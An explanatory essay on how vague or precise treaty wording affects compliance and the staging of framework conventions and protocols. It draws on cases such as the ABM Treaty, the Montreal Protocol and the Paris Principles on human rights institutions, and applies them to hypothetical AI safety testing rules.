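# Vague treaty wording, compliance, and the staging of binding AI safety rules

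## Vague and precise wording, and how a framework treaty works

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, but treaties vary widely in how precisely they state what a government must do. The 1985 Sulphur Protocol, part of a treaty system on cross-border air pollution, required each member to cut its yearly sulphur emissions, or the share that drifted abroad, by at least 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. This example comes from *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996), a survey of treaty designs by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has a duty that is also legally binding, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no date and no measure of success.

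Negotiators who cannot agree on a precise duty often accept a vague one and hope to make it more precise later. Environmental diplomats routinely do this by signing a general treaty, called a framework convention, and then adding detailed treaties, called protocols. Governments considering binding safety rules for artificial intelligence could do the same, so it matters how well this approach has worked elsewhere.

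### Obligation, precision and delegation

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which places international commitments on three scales. Obligation is how legally binding the commitment is. Precision is how exactly the rule states what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret, monitor or enforce the rule. A commitment can be high on any one of these scales and low on the other two.

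A text can be binding but vague, or precise but not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer binds its parties, but most of its substantive duties are worded generally or only as encouragement. Agenda 21, the action plan from the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, sets out detailed norms on many subjects, but its drafters clearly did not intend it to have legal force. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security in Europe, was also moderately precise, but its signatories specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations, to signal that it was not a treaty.

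The effect of vague wording depends on whether its interpretation is delegated to a court. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a phrase about as vague as anything in diplomacy. It works because US courts have built up more than a century of precedent on what it means. Most treaties have no such court. The governments bound by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves, and no world legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. Abbott and colleagues therefore treat precision as especially significant in international rules.

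Precision also differs from strictness. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a road where drivers normally go 50 miles per hour. A precise limit of 55 would change nothing, but a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40 if they took "slowly" to mean ten below normal. Abbott and colleagues regard this as an exception, though. Where no third party has the power to interpret a rule, they expect vague wording to let states interpret it in ways that suit them.

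Some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them, and lawyers therefore doubt whether they are legally binding. According to the US State Department's manual, vague undertakings with no criteria for performance often indicate that the parties did not intend to be bound.

### One duty in five wordings

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) call vague provisions, options and caveats "flexible language", as opposed to firm language. Vagueness differs from generality. A park rule against "vehicles" is general because it covers far more than a rule against "horse-drawn carriages", but hardly anyone would dispute that a lorry is a vehicle. A rule against "excessive noise" is vague because two honest people can listen to the same radio and disagree about whether it breaks the rule.

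The table below shows different wordings of one invented duty, to test dangerous AI models before release. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and their number is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. Annex A is an invented list of tests.

| Wording | The duty | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | From 1 January 2029, each party shall ensure that developers run the Annex A tests on every AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and file the results at least 30 days before release. | Training records against the threshold, results against the list of tests, filing date against release date |
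| Vague | Each party shall ensure that developers adequately test dangerous AI models before release. | Whether any test took place, but not whether it was "adequate" or the model "dangerous" |
| General | From 1 January 2029, each party shall ensure that developers run the Annex A tests on every AI model before release. | Whether each released model has a full set of results |
| Optional | Each party may require developers to run the Annex A tests before release. | Nothing that a party could breach |
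| Caveated | Each party shall, where possible and in light of national circumstances, ensure that developers run the Annex A tests on every AI model before release. | Which models went untested, but not whether testing them was "possible" |

The firm version doesn't apply to a developer who stops training just short of 10²⁶ operations, or to one who finds a way to reach the same abilities with less computing. The general version covers both and is nearly as easy to inspect, but it also covers every spam filter, so many governments would refuse to sign it.

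Real treaties contain all of these devices. Under a caveat in the 1992 climate convention, each party has to act on greenhouse gases only after considering its own development priorities and circumstances. Options are often written as menus. A convention on marine pollution from land, signed in Paris, let each state choose among regulating the quality of the environment, discharges into the sea, and the composition or use of products. A menu gives an inspector more to check than the word "may" alone, because a state that picks nothing is in breach.

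According to Good Authority, a political science site, negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement cared a great deal about which provisions used "shall" and which used "should" or "encourage". Strictly speaking, replacing "shall" with "should" lowers a provision's obligation but doesn't change its precision. If the firm version above used "should", an inspector could still check every item, but a failure would not be a breach.

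A treaty can be vague in some parts and firm in others. The UNFCCC survey describes a 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds, a class of air pollutants, that declares one of its annexes mandatory and the other three "recommendatory". When people call a treaty vague, they usually mean that it is vague where the negotiators disagreed.

### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires. A treaty is effective if it changed conduct or outcomes from what they would have been without it. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses "depth" to mean how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

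Imagine a country whose developers release 20 large AI models a year and would test 12 of them with no treaty at all.

- A treaty requires tests on at least 10. The developers test 12, as they would have done. Compliance is perfect, and depth and effect are both zero.
- A stricter treaty requires tests on all 20, a depth of 8. The developers test 17. The country is in breach, and 5 more models go through testing than otherwise would have.
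- A vague treaty requires tests on "an appropriate share". The developers test 15. The effect is 3 models, and nobody can settle whether the country complied.

Ranking these treaties by clear compliance would put the useless one first. Under that treaty, testing could even fall from 12 models to 10 without a breach. Putnam points out in *Resurrecting Compliance* that this can happen whenever a state starts above a treaty's minimum. Downs and colleagues compare the problem to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra can make few mistakes by choosing easy pieces, and states choose their treaties in much the same way.

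Compliance with the vague treaty in the example is also hard to judge. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that judging compliance requires a concrete idea of what the rule demands, while judging effectiveness requires only establishing whether conduct changed. Anyone who studies vague rules will therefore often have to measure what states did, because there is no agreed standard to measure them against.

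All the effects above depend on the figure of 12, which nobody observes in practice. Downs and colleagues concede that any estimate of it is crude. They suggest basing it on either the situation when states signed or the trend before that, and the choice affects the result. If testing had been rising by 2 models a year before the treaty, extending the trend would give 14 for the following year, and the stricter treaty's effect would shrink from 5 to 3.

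### From framework to protocol

International law does not define a framework convention. According to Matz-Lück's *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (2009), such treaties set objectives, some broad commitments and a system of governance, and leave detailed rules and targets to parallel or later agreements. In *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester argue for such a treaty on engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. They note that framework conventions often contain specific and even elaborate duties on research, reporting and the exchange of information. A treaty can therefore have precise reporting duties even if its rules on conduct are vague.

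Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester argue that governments guard their control over domestic policy and will not accept concrete duties while they are unsure how serious a problem is or which remedy works. A weak first text gets more governments to take part. They accept that such a text can do little to change behaviour in the short term, so the approach depends on what follows.

Suppose governments put the vague testing duty from the table into a framework convention on AI. Negotiators first settle the wording, a step called adoption. The default rule at a treaty conference is a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007) describes how environmental negotiators in practice mostly proceed by consensus, working through the draft and removing objections until no delegation has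 any left. Using a vaguer word is often the easiest way to remove an objection.

States then sign the treaty. Where a treaty is subject to ratification, as these treaties are, signing obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification but does not yet bind it to the treaty's duties. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, and the delay before ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty enters into force once the number of states set in its text have ratified it, and only for states that have consented.

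From then on, the members meet regularly as the conference of the parties. In most of the newer environmental treaties, this body prepares and adopts any later rules, and it has up to four ways to turn a vague requirement such as "adequately test dangerous AI models" into a rule an inspector could use.

The parties to a framework convention can adopt a protocol, a further treaty normally open only to members of the convention. Each state must ratify the protocol separately, so a government can stay in the convention without joining it. The parties can also amend the convention's existing text. Amendments usually need ratification too, bind only the states that ratify them, and can take a very long time to enter into force. In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention adopted an amendment banning hazardous waste exports from industrialised countries to the rest of the world, and Gehring found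 that it was still not in force in August 2006.

Changing an annex is quicker. Annexes hold lists and technical detail, and many treaties let the conference revise them by vote. The change then takes effect automatically, often after 90 days, for every party that does not object. The founding treaty determines what an annex can contain. The whaling convention puts its hunting rules in an annex of this kind, whereas the climate convention, as the UNFCCC secretariat noted, limits annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive material.

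The most forceful device is the adjustment procedure of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals they already control by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Six months later the new limit binds all parties, including those that voted against it. Gehring suspected that this went too far for most governments, since the parties had made every adjustment up to 2007 by consensus and Gehring knew of no other treaty system that had copied the procedure. If an AI treaty put the limit of 10²⁶ operations in its main text, lowering it could take years of ratifications, while an adjustment clause could shorten that to one meeting and six months.

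Sources disagree about whether the framework method is fast. The United Nations guide says protocols of this kind simplify and speed up treaty-making. Matz-Lück argues that frameworks and protocols are subject to the ordinary law of treaties and so are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. Matz-Lück is surely right about the law, since a protocol needs its own negotiation and ratifications. A framework does save the trouble of assembling everyone, because the meeting, the secretariat and often a shared body of science already exist. The real gain in speed comes from annex and adjustment clauses, but negotiators have to write those in at the start, when they know least about what they will want to tighten.

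Whether vague wording lowers compliance with the text that contains it is a separate question from whether it leads to a firmer text later. A framework convention that changed nobody's conduct for ten years may still have been worth signing if it led to a protocol that did. Governments that follow a loose duty fairly well may never see a reason to write a better one. Researchers study compliance by comparing what states or people do under different wordings. To study whether firmer texts follow, they have to track particular treaties for decades, and there are few to track.

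## Theories of how vagueness weakens compliance or helps states agree

In the early 1990s, the prevailing theory of international relations held that governments break treaties deliberately, when doing so benefits them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that deliberate violation is rare, and that apparent breaches more often come from ambiguous wording, from governments that lack the means to do what they promised, or from the years that large social and economic changes take. Chayes and Chayes presented this as an assumption they had not proved, because they thought nobody could measure how well states comply with treaties in general. They chose it over the prevailing view because they found it more useful for improving treaties.

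Some ambiguity is accidental, because drafters can't foresee every case, but some is deliberate. Chayes and Chayes write that when negotiators foresee a disagreement they can't settle, they cover it with wording that each party can read as it likes. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. The parties may later argue over the wording that got them all to sign.

### How vague wording could weaken compliance

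Vague wording can cause disputes even if nobody acts in bad faith. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences. On its traditional reading, it banned tests of "components" of a space-based system. In the 1980s the US Defense Department wanted to run such tests, so it set up a legal unit to decide which items counted as components. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied its rules conscientiously and cleared items whose design kept them from working as components. But the rules were secret, and outsiders often couldn't see the design limits. The United States would probably not have accepted the same explanation from the Soviet Union.

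This explains why vague rules produce disputes, but not quite why they would lower compliance. Chayes and Chayes treat ambiguity like a defence in court. If the other parties accept a government's reading of a rule, that government has not breached it. By that standard, a vague treaty could have an excellent compliance record while hardly affecting what governments do.

Vague wording also gives cover to governments that want to evade a rule. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand along the "periphery" of national territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The next Soviet radar went up at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 km from the nearest border, and some observers thought American silence had encouraged the choice of site. After years of American complaints, the Soviet government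 admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The word "periphery" gave some cover, but its core meaning was clear enough that the Soviet Union could not deny the breach indefinitely.

Pressure on a government works only if somebody can see what it did, compare that with the rule and penalize it for a violation. Vague wording makes that comparison harder. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, notes that precision narrows the range of reasonable interpretations and so makes a violation harder to deny. Without an agreed meaning, other states can't easily justify retaliation, and a court has no standard to apply unless it has the authority to develop one. Voters also can't tell whether their government broke its word, which may matter a lot. Simmons describes political scientist Xinyuan Dai's theory that even treaty bodies with no enforcement power improve compliance,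 because they give voters information to use against a government.

Precise wording makes it easier to compare conduct with a rule, but it does not ensure compliance. From 1954, ships had to keep their oil discharges within a legal limit, yet discharges were three to thirty times that limit until 1978, according to figures that Downs and colleagues cite. In 1978, regulators began requiring tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Port authorities could check a ship's certificate and detain the ship, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance with the equipment rule became almost perfect.

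Governments also break precise rules knowingly. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which caused real confusion about what Japcould build on its Pacific islands. But Japan and Italy built cruisers 20 per cent larger than they had announced, and Downs and colleagues point out that unclear wording can't explain that. Kokkvoll Tveit (2018), in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*, describes a less blatant case, in which Norway fell far short of its 2010 target for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. Kokkvoll Tveit found little evidence for the kind of explanation that Chayes and Chayes favour. The case also doesn't fit well with the idea that governments simply ignore costly duties, because Norway did tax the emissions in 2007, though too late to meet the deadline.

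A precise rule also makes clear exactly what a government may still do. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales to the United States "voluntarily". There was no official quota, so the ban arguably did not apply, and a count of official quotas would not include the deal. GATT's drafters had partly prepared for such moves by adding a vague provision that let a member complain about any measure that took away benefits it expected, "whether or not it conflicts with the provisions of this Agreement".

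### How vague wording could help states agree

When governments disagree on only one point, constructive ambiguity lets the rest of the treaty take effect. Chayes and Chayes add that even without such a deadlock, broad wording can be the wiser choice if drafters trust the people who will apply it. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 commits its members to "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid" and has proved very durable, but it is an easy case because the members faced a common enemy and wanted the alliance to work. Constructive ambiguity also helps only if the treaty is worth having without the disputed point. If governments agree that developers should test dangerous AI models but not on which models are dangerous, little of the treaty can take effect. A general rule may work better than a vague one here, if people agree more readily on what it covers.

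Governments may also resist precision because they fear getting stuck with a bad rule. A treaty that lists particular safety tests could oblige developers to keep running them long after they have become useless. Negotiators can deal with this by putting an end date on the rule. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* presents a formal model in which states use fixed-term agreements more when they are more uncertain about the future, and a random sample of agreements supported this prediction. If a precise duty lapses after five years, compliance can still be checked until then, though the expiry gives opponents an easy chance to end the duty. Annexes and adjustment clauses also make rules easier to update. Uncertainty is therefore a better argument for rules that are easy to revise than for vague ones, unless governments know too little to write any precise rule.

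Some governments cannot comply with a precise rule. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it controlled. Most of the others were developing countries that, according to Chayes and Chayes, could not comply without technical help. A vaguer duty would have kept these countries out of breach without producing the data.

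Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, model this problem for environmental treaties using game theory. Each country chooses how much effort to put into cutting pollution. The cut it achieves equals its effort plus a capacity term, which is positive for a strong administration and negative for a weak one. Other countries can't observe this term during the talks. Every country benefits from every cut, but only the country making the cut bears the burden, so countries acting alone do too little. The treaty's standard is the effort that would be best for the members jointly. Negotiators choose how precisely to write it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

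A government loses support at home if it does more than its own voters want, and loses reputation abroad if it falls short of the standard. The model multiplies the reputational loss by the precision of the treaty. A member's effort is then:

effort = (1 − w) × effort alone + w × treaty standard − w × capacity

Here w = pr/(1 + pr), where p is precision and r is how much the government cares about its reputation abroad relative to politics at home. When precision is zero, w is zero, and every member acts as it would without a treaty.

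Suppose there are four strong states with a capacity of +4 and one weak state with a capacity of −4. Each unit of pollution cut adds 10 to every country's payoff, and a country's effort lowers its own payoff by half the effort squared, so a country acting alone chooses an effort of 10. The joint standard is 10 times the number of members, which is 40 if only the strong states join and 50 if all five do. The example sets r to 1 and compares full precision (w = 0.5) with a precision of two thirds (w = 0.4).

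| | Precise wording | Vaguer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state's loss from its own extra effort if it joins | 242 | 155 |
| Its gain from the extra effort its joining draws from the others | 200 | 160 |
| Does it join? | No | Yes |
| Effort of each strong state | 23 | 24.4 |
| Effort of the weak state | 10 | 27.6 |
| Total effort | 102 | 125.2 |

In this example the vaguer treaty achieves more because it brings in the weak state, whose participation raises the standard for everyone. If the weak state had joined the precise treaty, total effort would have been 144. Helping it meet the precise standard would have been worthwhile if the help cost less than the extra cuts were worth.

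Kassab and Zaki find that precision tends to increase membership when most of the negotiating states have strong administrations, because such states join partly to raise the standard for one another. When administrative capacity is evenly spread or mostly low, precision reduces membership. Their account of the evenly spread case is inconsistent, since the stated result has the weaker states dropping out but the explanation beneath it has the strongest doing so.

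The model assumes that vagueness lowers compliance, because it ties the reputational loss to precision, so it can't be evidence for that effect. Kassab and Zaki also ran a statistical test on five ozone and climate treaties, but it doesn't settle much. Vaguer treaties had fewer ratifications, but the test measured vagueness by multiplying each treaty's score by one if a country had ratified and by zero if it hadn't, so the measure itself depended on ratification. Vagueness was also associated with slightly higher carbon dioxide emissions, though this was statistically significant in only one of the test's two versions.

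### The selection problem

Downs and colleagues warn that high compliance may only reflect shallow treaties, and the same selection problem applies to wording. Governments accept precise language most readily where they already do what it requires, so a simple comparison of precise and vague wording attributes compliance to precision when the real reason is that complying was easy.

The table shows how 100 states would behave under two invented duties. Suppose a researcher has a good independent measure of conduct for both, and so can score conduct even under the vague versions.

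| Duty | States doing it with no treaty | With vague wording | With precise wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a yearly list of AI accidents | 90 | 91 | 94 |
| Protect advanced AI models from theft | 30 | 55 | 65 |

Negotiators write the easy duty, publishing accident lists, in precise terms and leave the hard one, protecting models from theft, vague. The researcher sees 94 states complying with the precise rule and 55 with the vague one, a gap of 39. But precise wording adds only 3 states for the accident lists and would add only 10 for theft protection. The vague rule has also changed far more states' behavior, since 25 protect their models because of it and only 4 publish lists because of the treaty. The researcher can't see any of this, because nobody observes how states would have behaved under the wording that negotiators didn't choose.

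The bias can also make precise wording look worse than it is. The 1963 nuclear test ban was two or three pages long, while START, the later US–Soviet treaty on reducing nuclear arms, was the size of a telephone book. Chayes and Chayes explain that the United States had come to prefer detail because it left less room for interpretation. If governments write precisely where they trust each other least, precise rules will cover the hardest duties. In the example, negotiators would then make the theft duty precise and leave the accident lists vague. The researcher would see 65 states complying with the precise rule and 91 with the vague one, and might conclude that precision reduces compliance.

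Simmons warns that statistical corrections for selection are highly imperfect. It is safer to compare the same duty under different wordings, or to assign the wording at random.

Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their illustration, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if cheating brings two periods of punishment, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but in the model generally, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of keeping the treaty as the treaty gets deeper. This is a problem for plans to start with loose rules and tighten them later, because compliance with an undemanding first treaty is poor evidence of how states will behave under a strict second one.

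Chayes and Chayes had a partial answer to the charge of shallowness, which is that governments discover and revise their interests during years of negotiation. If so, a government may change its policy because of the talks but before it signs, and anyone who measures from the date of signing would wrongly conclude that it would have made the change anyway. Downs and colleagues also concede that the deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War were made without enforcement provisions, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains those cuts better than the treaties do.

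### How a loose first treaty could lead to a firm one, or block it

Chayes and Chayes note that the practice of starting with weak duties and tightening them later goes back at least to the International Labour Organization. Its members at first promised only to put the organisation's draft conventions before their national authorities, and a series of specific labour conventions followed.

Joint research can help if governments hold back because they doubt how serious a problem is. It helps less when a government accepts the science but objects to the cost. Regular meetings also create personal commitments. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec, whom Chayes and Chayes quote, compared GATT's early meetings to a reunion of its drafters, who would have been embarrassed to break their own rules.

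Negotiators can also learn from disputes over a vague clause what to specify next. In the 1970s the United States covered missile silos with opaque shelters during construction, although the SALT I arms agreement banned deliberate concealment. The text of its successor, SALT II, banned shelters that impeded verification.

A treaty can also build support at home, because it gives officials a programme to run and campaigners a promise to quote. Chayes and Chayes call human rights treaties an important catalyst of the 1980s revolutions in Latin America and Eastern Europe, even though some governments had signed with no serious intention of complying. They support this large claim with only a few sentences, but the example shows how a treaty could have more effect than a government intended when it signed.

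Vague wording makes it harder for states to build trust, because they learn to trust each other by seeing promises kept and often can't tell whether a vague promise has been kept. Signing a vague treaty may not reveal much about a government's sincerity either. Simmons explains that a commitment separates sincere governments from opportunists only if making it requires some sacrifice. Precise reporting duties could make up for some of this, because states would at least see who files honest reports.

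A loose treaty may also make a firm one less likely. Governments can point to it as proof that they have acted, and public pressure then fades. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution programme. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution continued to rise.

The main attraction of vague wording is wide membership, but this brings in governments that would have refused a firm rule, and a consensus procedure then lets each of them block one. Under GATT, for example, either party to a dispute could block the adoption of a ruling, and members used sanctions only once in the treaty's history. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT's system in 1995, reversed the rule, so that a ruling now stands unless every member agrees to reject it. According to Downs and colleagues, some scholars credit this reform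 to American threats of unilateral retaliation, which would mean that members escaped the consensus rule because of pressure from outside it.

A reluctant state doesn't always need to block a protocol, since it can decline to join. The others can then go ahead if they benefit without it. Downs and colleagues suggested a different order, starting with a small group of states that are ready for a deep commitment. They admitted that they did not know whether states had to choose between acting strongly on a problem and building a wide community, a question that Downs later took up with Danish and Barsoom.

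### What each account predicts

Several of these theories could be true at once, but they predict different results when researchers compare firm and vague versions of the same duty.

| If this matters most | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Clearer wording reduces disputes even where nobody can punish a breach. |
| Cover for evasion | Firm wording changes conduct most where governments dislike the duty and others can watch them. |
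| Lack of a standard for critics | Firm wording leads to more complaints and lawsuits, and works best where courts and the press are free. |
| Loopholes | Firm wording improves the conduct it names, while similar conduct it doesn't name gets worse or effort shifts away from vaguer duties. |
| Weak capacity | Firm wording leaves weak states outside the treaty or in breach, and money and training help more than redrafting. |
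| Selection | The gap between precise and vague rules shrinks or reverses once the duty is the same. |

For framework treaties, the evidence is mostly in the order of events. If loose treaties lead to firm ones, problems with a framework treaty should get firm rules sooner than similar problems without one, and reluctant governments should change position after joint reports or meetings. If a loose treaty relieves pressure to act, national lawmaking should slow after governments sign it. If vetoes are the obstacle to firm rules, proposals with majority support should keep failing under consensus and succeed where the parties can vote.

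Downs and colleagues offer a rival explanation for success. They think changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If so, states should adopt firm rules after complying becomes cheaper, whether or not they agreed on a framework first. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when a framework treaty and a fall in costs both came before the same protocol.

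## A natural experiment on firm and flexible wording

States would never let researchers assign the wording of a real treaty at random, but Linos and Pegram found something close to that in the Paris Principles of 1991. The Principles set a global standard for national human rights institutions, which are independent public bodies, such as commissions and ombudsmen, that monitor how a government treats people. They used firm wording for some features of these institutions but not for others. Researchers call this a natural experiment because circumstances outside their control decided which features got the firm wording.

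### Three days in Paris

About fifty people from 35 countries attended a workshop in Paris in October 1991. They came from existing institutions, campaign groups, UN agencies and a few governments. Many governments stayed away because the workshop's official aim was only to encourage cooperation. Linos and Pegram established from minutes and interviews that delegates spent the first two days describing their own institutions, while four of them, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft in private. The four presented it on the last day, and the meeting adopted it unanimously without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed the unchanged text without a vote in December 1993. Some observers suspect that many delegations didn't know what they were endorsing.

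Governments normally take almost a decade to negotiate a human rights treaty, which gives diplomats time to soften the clauses they dislike. In Paris they had almost no chance to do so. This eases the selection problem, because firm wording there was not a sign that governments expected a duty to be easy to meet.

Ignorance about ombudsmen also shaped the text. Few Latin American ombudsmen attended, and one person close to the talks recalled that "we literally did not know that the Spanish Defensor del Pueblo existed", referring to Spain's human rights ombudsman, a model for much of Latin America. Several features typical of ombudsmen were made optional or left out.

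The drafting was partly deliberate, though. De Beco and Murray's *A Commentary on the Paris Principles on National Human Rights Institutions* points out that the drafters had interests of their own. No delegate wanted the new standard to exclude their own institution, which was a reason to keep the wording flexible wherever existing institutions differed. The drafters also made some clauses firm on purpose. In *The Paris Principles*, published by the European human rights office ODIHR, one drafter explains that the group insisted that institutions have a basis in legislation because they had seen presidents abolish institutions by decree when they had been created that way.

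### Twenty-two features

Linos and Pegram had law students examine the founding charters and related records of institutions in 107 countries for 22 features that protect an institution's independence or give it power. They sorted the features by whether the Principles recommended them in firm language, in flexible language or not at all. The omitted features had been on the workshop's agenda, but the delegates ran out of time.

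| Wording | Features | Average share of pre-1991 institutions with them | Importance (out of 5) | Difficulty (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (8) | Broad mandate; basis in constitution or law; power to start investigations; civil society representation; bringing national law into line with human rights treaties; education; advice on legislation; work with international organisations | 63% | 4.5 | 2.54 |
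| Flexible (9) | No government representatives; members not chosen by the executive; long terms; reappointment; hearing individual complaints; enforcement powers; referring complaints; compelling evidence; annual report | 64% | 4.0 | 2.53 |
| Omitted (5) | Immunity for members; dismissal only for cause; filing briefs in court; prison oversight; a single head | 48% | 4.1 | 2.22 |

The firm features were no more common before 1991 than the flexible ones and no easier to introduce, which suggests that the drafters did not save firm wording for easy features. The two kinds also caused about equal controversy at the workshop.

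The importance and difficulty scores come from 36 experts, who rated the firm features slightly more important than the flexible ones. That difference could explain some of the firm features' later spread, since a sincere government might adopt the most important features first. But adding the experts' ratings to the analysis hardly changed the estimated effect of firm wording. Authoritarian governments were also less likely to adopt features that experts considered important, so importance can't explain why firm features spread among those governments. However, the experts gave their ratings in 2013, after two decades of the Principles, which may have influenced what they considered important.

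### What governments adopted

The first analysis covers only institutions founded after the workshop. The table gives the estimated probability that a new institution had a given feature, holding other measured characteristics at their averages.

| States founding an institution after the workshop | Omitted feature | Firmly worded feature |
|---|---|---|
| All (62) | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Democracies (41) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
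| Authoritarian states (21) | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Flexible wording had no detectable effect compared with leaving a feature out. Because every country faced the same 22 features, Linos and Pegram could also compare features within each country. This removes the influence of anything that affects a country's whole design, such as national wealth. The within-country comparison gave nearly the same results.

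Firm wording was associated with an increase of 39 percentage points in authoritarian states and 13 in democracies. This difference fits the theory that vague wording gives governments an excuse to avoid duties they dislike better than it fits the idea that firm wording works mainly through free courts and a free press, although foreign critics can also read a charter.

The second analysis compares these institutions with those founded before the workshop.

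| States | Firm features, before | Firm features, after | Flexible features, before | Flexible features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Democracies | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Authoritarian states | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The most striking change was in authoritarian states, where flexible features fell from 0.64 to 0.44, a drop statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The rise in firm features was significant at the same level for all states together, but only marginally significant within each group.

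### Did governments trade one feature for another?

Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments adopted firmly worded features in place of flexible ones. Such governments want credit for having a human rights institution but fear a powerful one. Critics can easily see when a firmly worded feature is missing, but a government that leaves out a flexible one can still claim to follow the Principles. A government that will accept only so much oversight will therefore focus on the features others can check.

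The trade could leave an institution weaker overall. At the average rates above, an authoritarian state's institution gained about 1.3 of the eight firm features and lost 1.8 of the nine flexible ones. A researcher who counted only total features would see a small decline and miss the two larger changes.

Chile is the best-documented example. Its dictatorship ended in 1990, but conservatives delayed the creation of a human rights institution until 2009 because they feared it would revisit the dictatorship. Chile adopted several features that the Principles worded firmly but that were rare in the region, such as civil society representation. It left out the power to hear individual complaints, which the Principles made optional but which ombudsmen in most Latin American countries had. The minister responsible argued that under the Principles this power was "not indispensable". The UN's regional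 human rights representative objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without it. Advocates of a stronger institution were therefore arguing against a strict reading of the UN standard.

The minister used flexible wording as cover, though the government may have wanted a weak institution anyway. Chile was also a democracy by 2009, whereas flexible features became rarer in authoritarian states. Linos and Pegram attribute Chile's similarity to those states to its recent past.

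The statistical evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence that firm wording worked. The analysis compares different countries before and after the workshop, and judging by the sample sizes, only nine of the authoritarian institutions in it predate the workshop. Linos and Pegram call this result tentative. They found that early and late founders had similar levels of wealth, democracy and respect for human rights, and argue that any remaining difference between the groups should have moved all 22 features in the same direction.

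That argument supports the rise in firm features better than it supports substitution. Suppose the authoritarian governments that founded institutions after 1991 wanted weaker ones and would have included about 45 per cent of all the features if the Principles had never existed. Suppose also that firm wording then raised the firm features to about 80 per cent and left the rest unchanged. The figures would look much the same, but no government would have given up a flexible feature to make room for a firm one.

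Omitted features also became rarer in authoritarian states, and the drop in flexible features wasn't significantly larger, so flexible wording itself probably didn't put governments off. The finding that flexible wording did no better than omission is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on comparing early founders with late ones.

### Other explanations

The wording differed between the 22 features but was the same for all 107 countries. The study's margins of error allow for chance differences between countries but not between features, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are. Checking each feature separately is reassuring, because nearly every firm feature that had room to spread did so, and this was rare among the others. For example, the share of institutions with the power to advise on legislation rose from 63 to 79 per cent, according to Good Authority.

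A more serious problem is that the wording followed the model the drafters knew best, the commission. Features common in ombudsmen but rare in commissions were therefore more likely to end up flexible or omitted. If governments later copied commissions as a package, firm features would have spread even if nobody had paid attention to "shall" and "may". UN advice may have encouraged this. Australia brought its own draft to the workshop, and Brian Burdekin, its human rights commissioner at the time, was later the UN's special adviser on national institutions, from 1995 to 2003. The debate in Chile is useful evidence here because politicians argued explicitly about what the Principles required.

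Governments also had to consider how their institutions would be graded. About ten years after the workshop, the institutions' own international network began accrediting members according to how well they complied with the Principles. Linos and Pegram suspect that firm features spread partly because the network gave an "A" to institutions that had all of them. *Architects of Their Own Making* (2016), their paper, describes this monitoring as an important reason why later institutions had as many safeguards as earlier ones. The grades brought little beyond status and speaking rights in some UN bodies, but they gave campaigners a simple rating to quote. Firm wording probably makes grading easier, so the two may work together, and the same wording might have achieved less without grading. Comparing institutions founded before and after accreditation began would help to separate the two effects.

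### Vague, optional or qualified?

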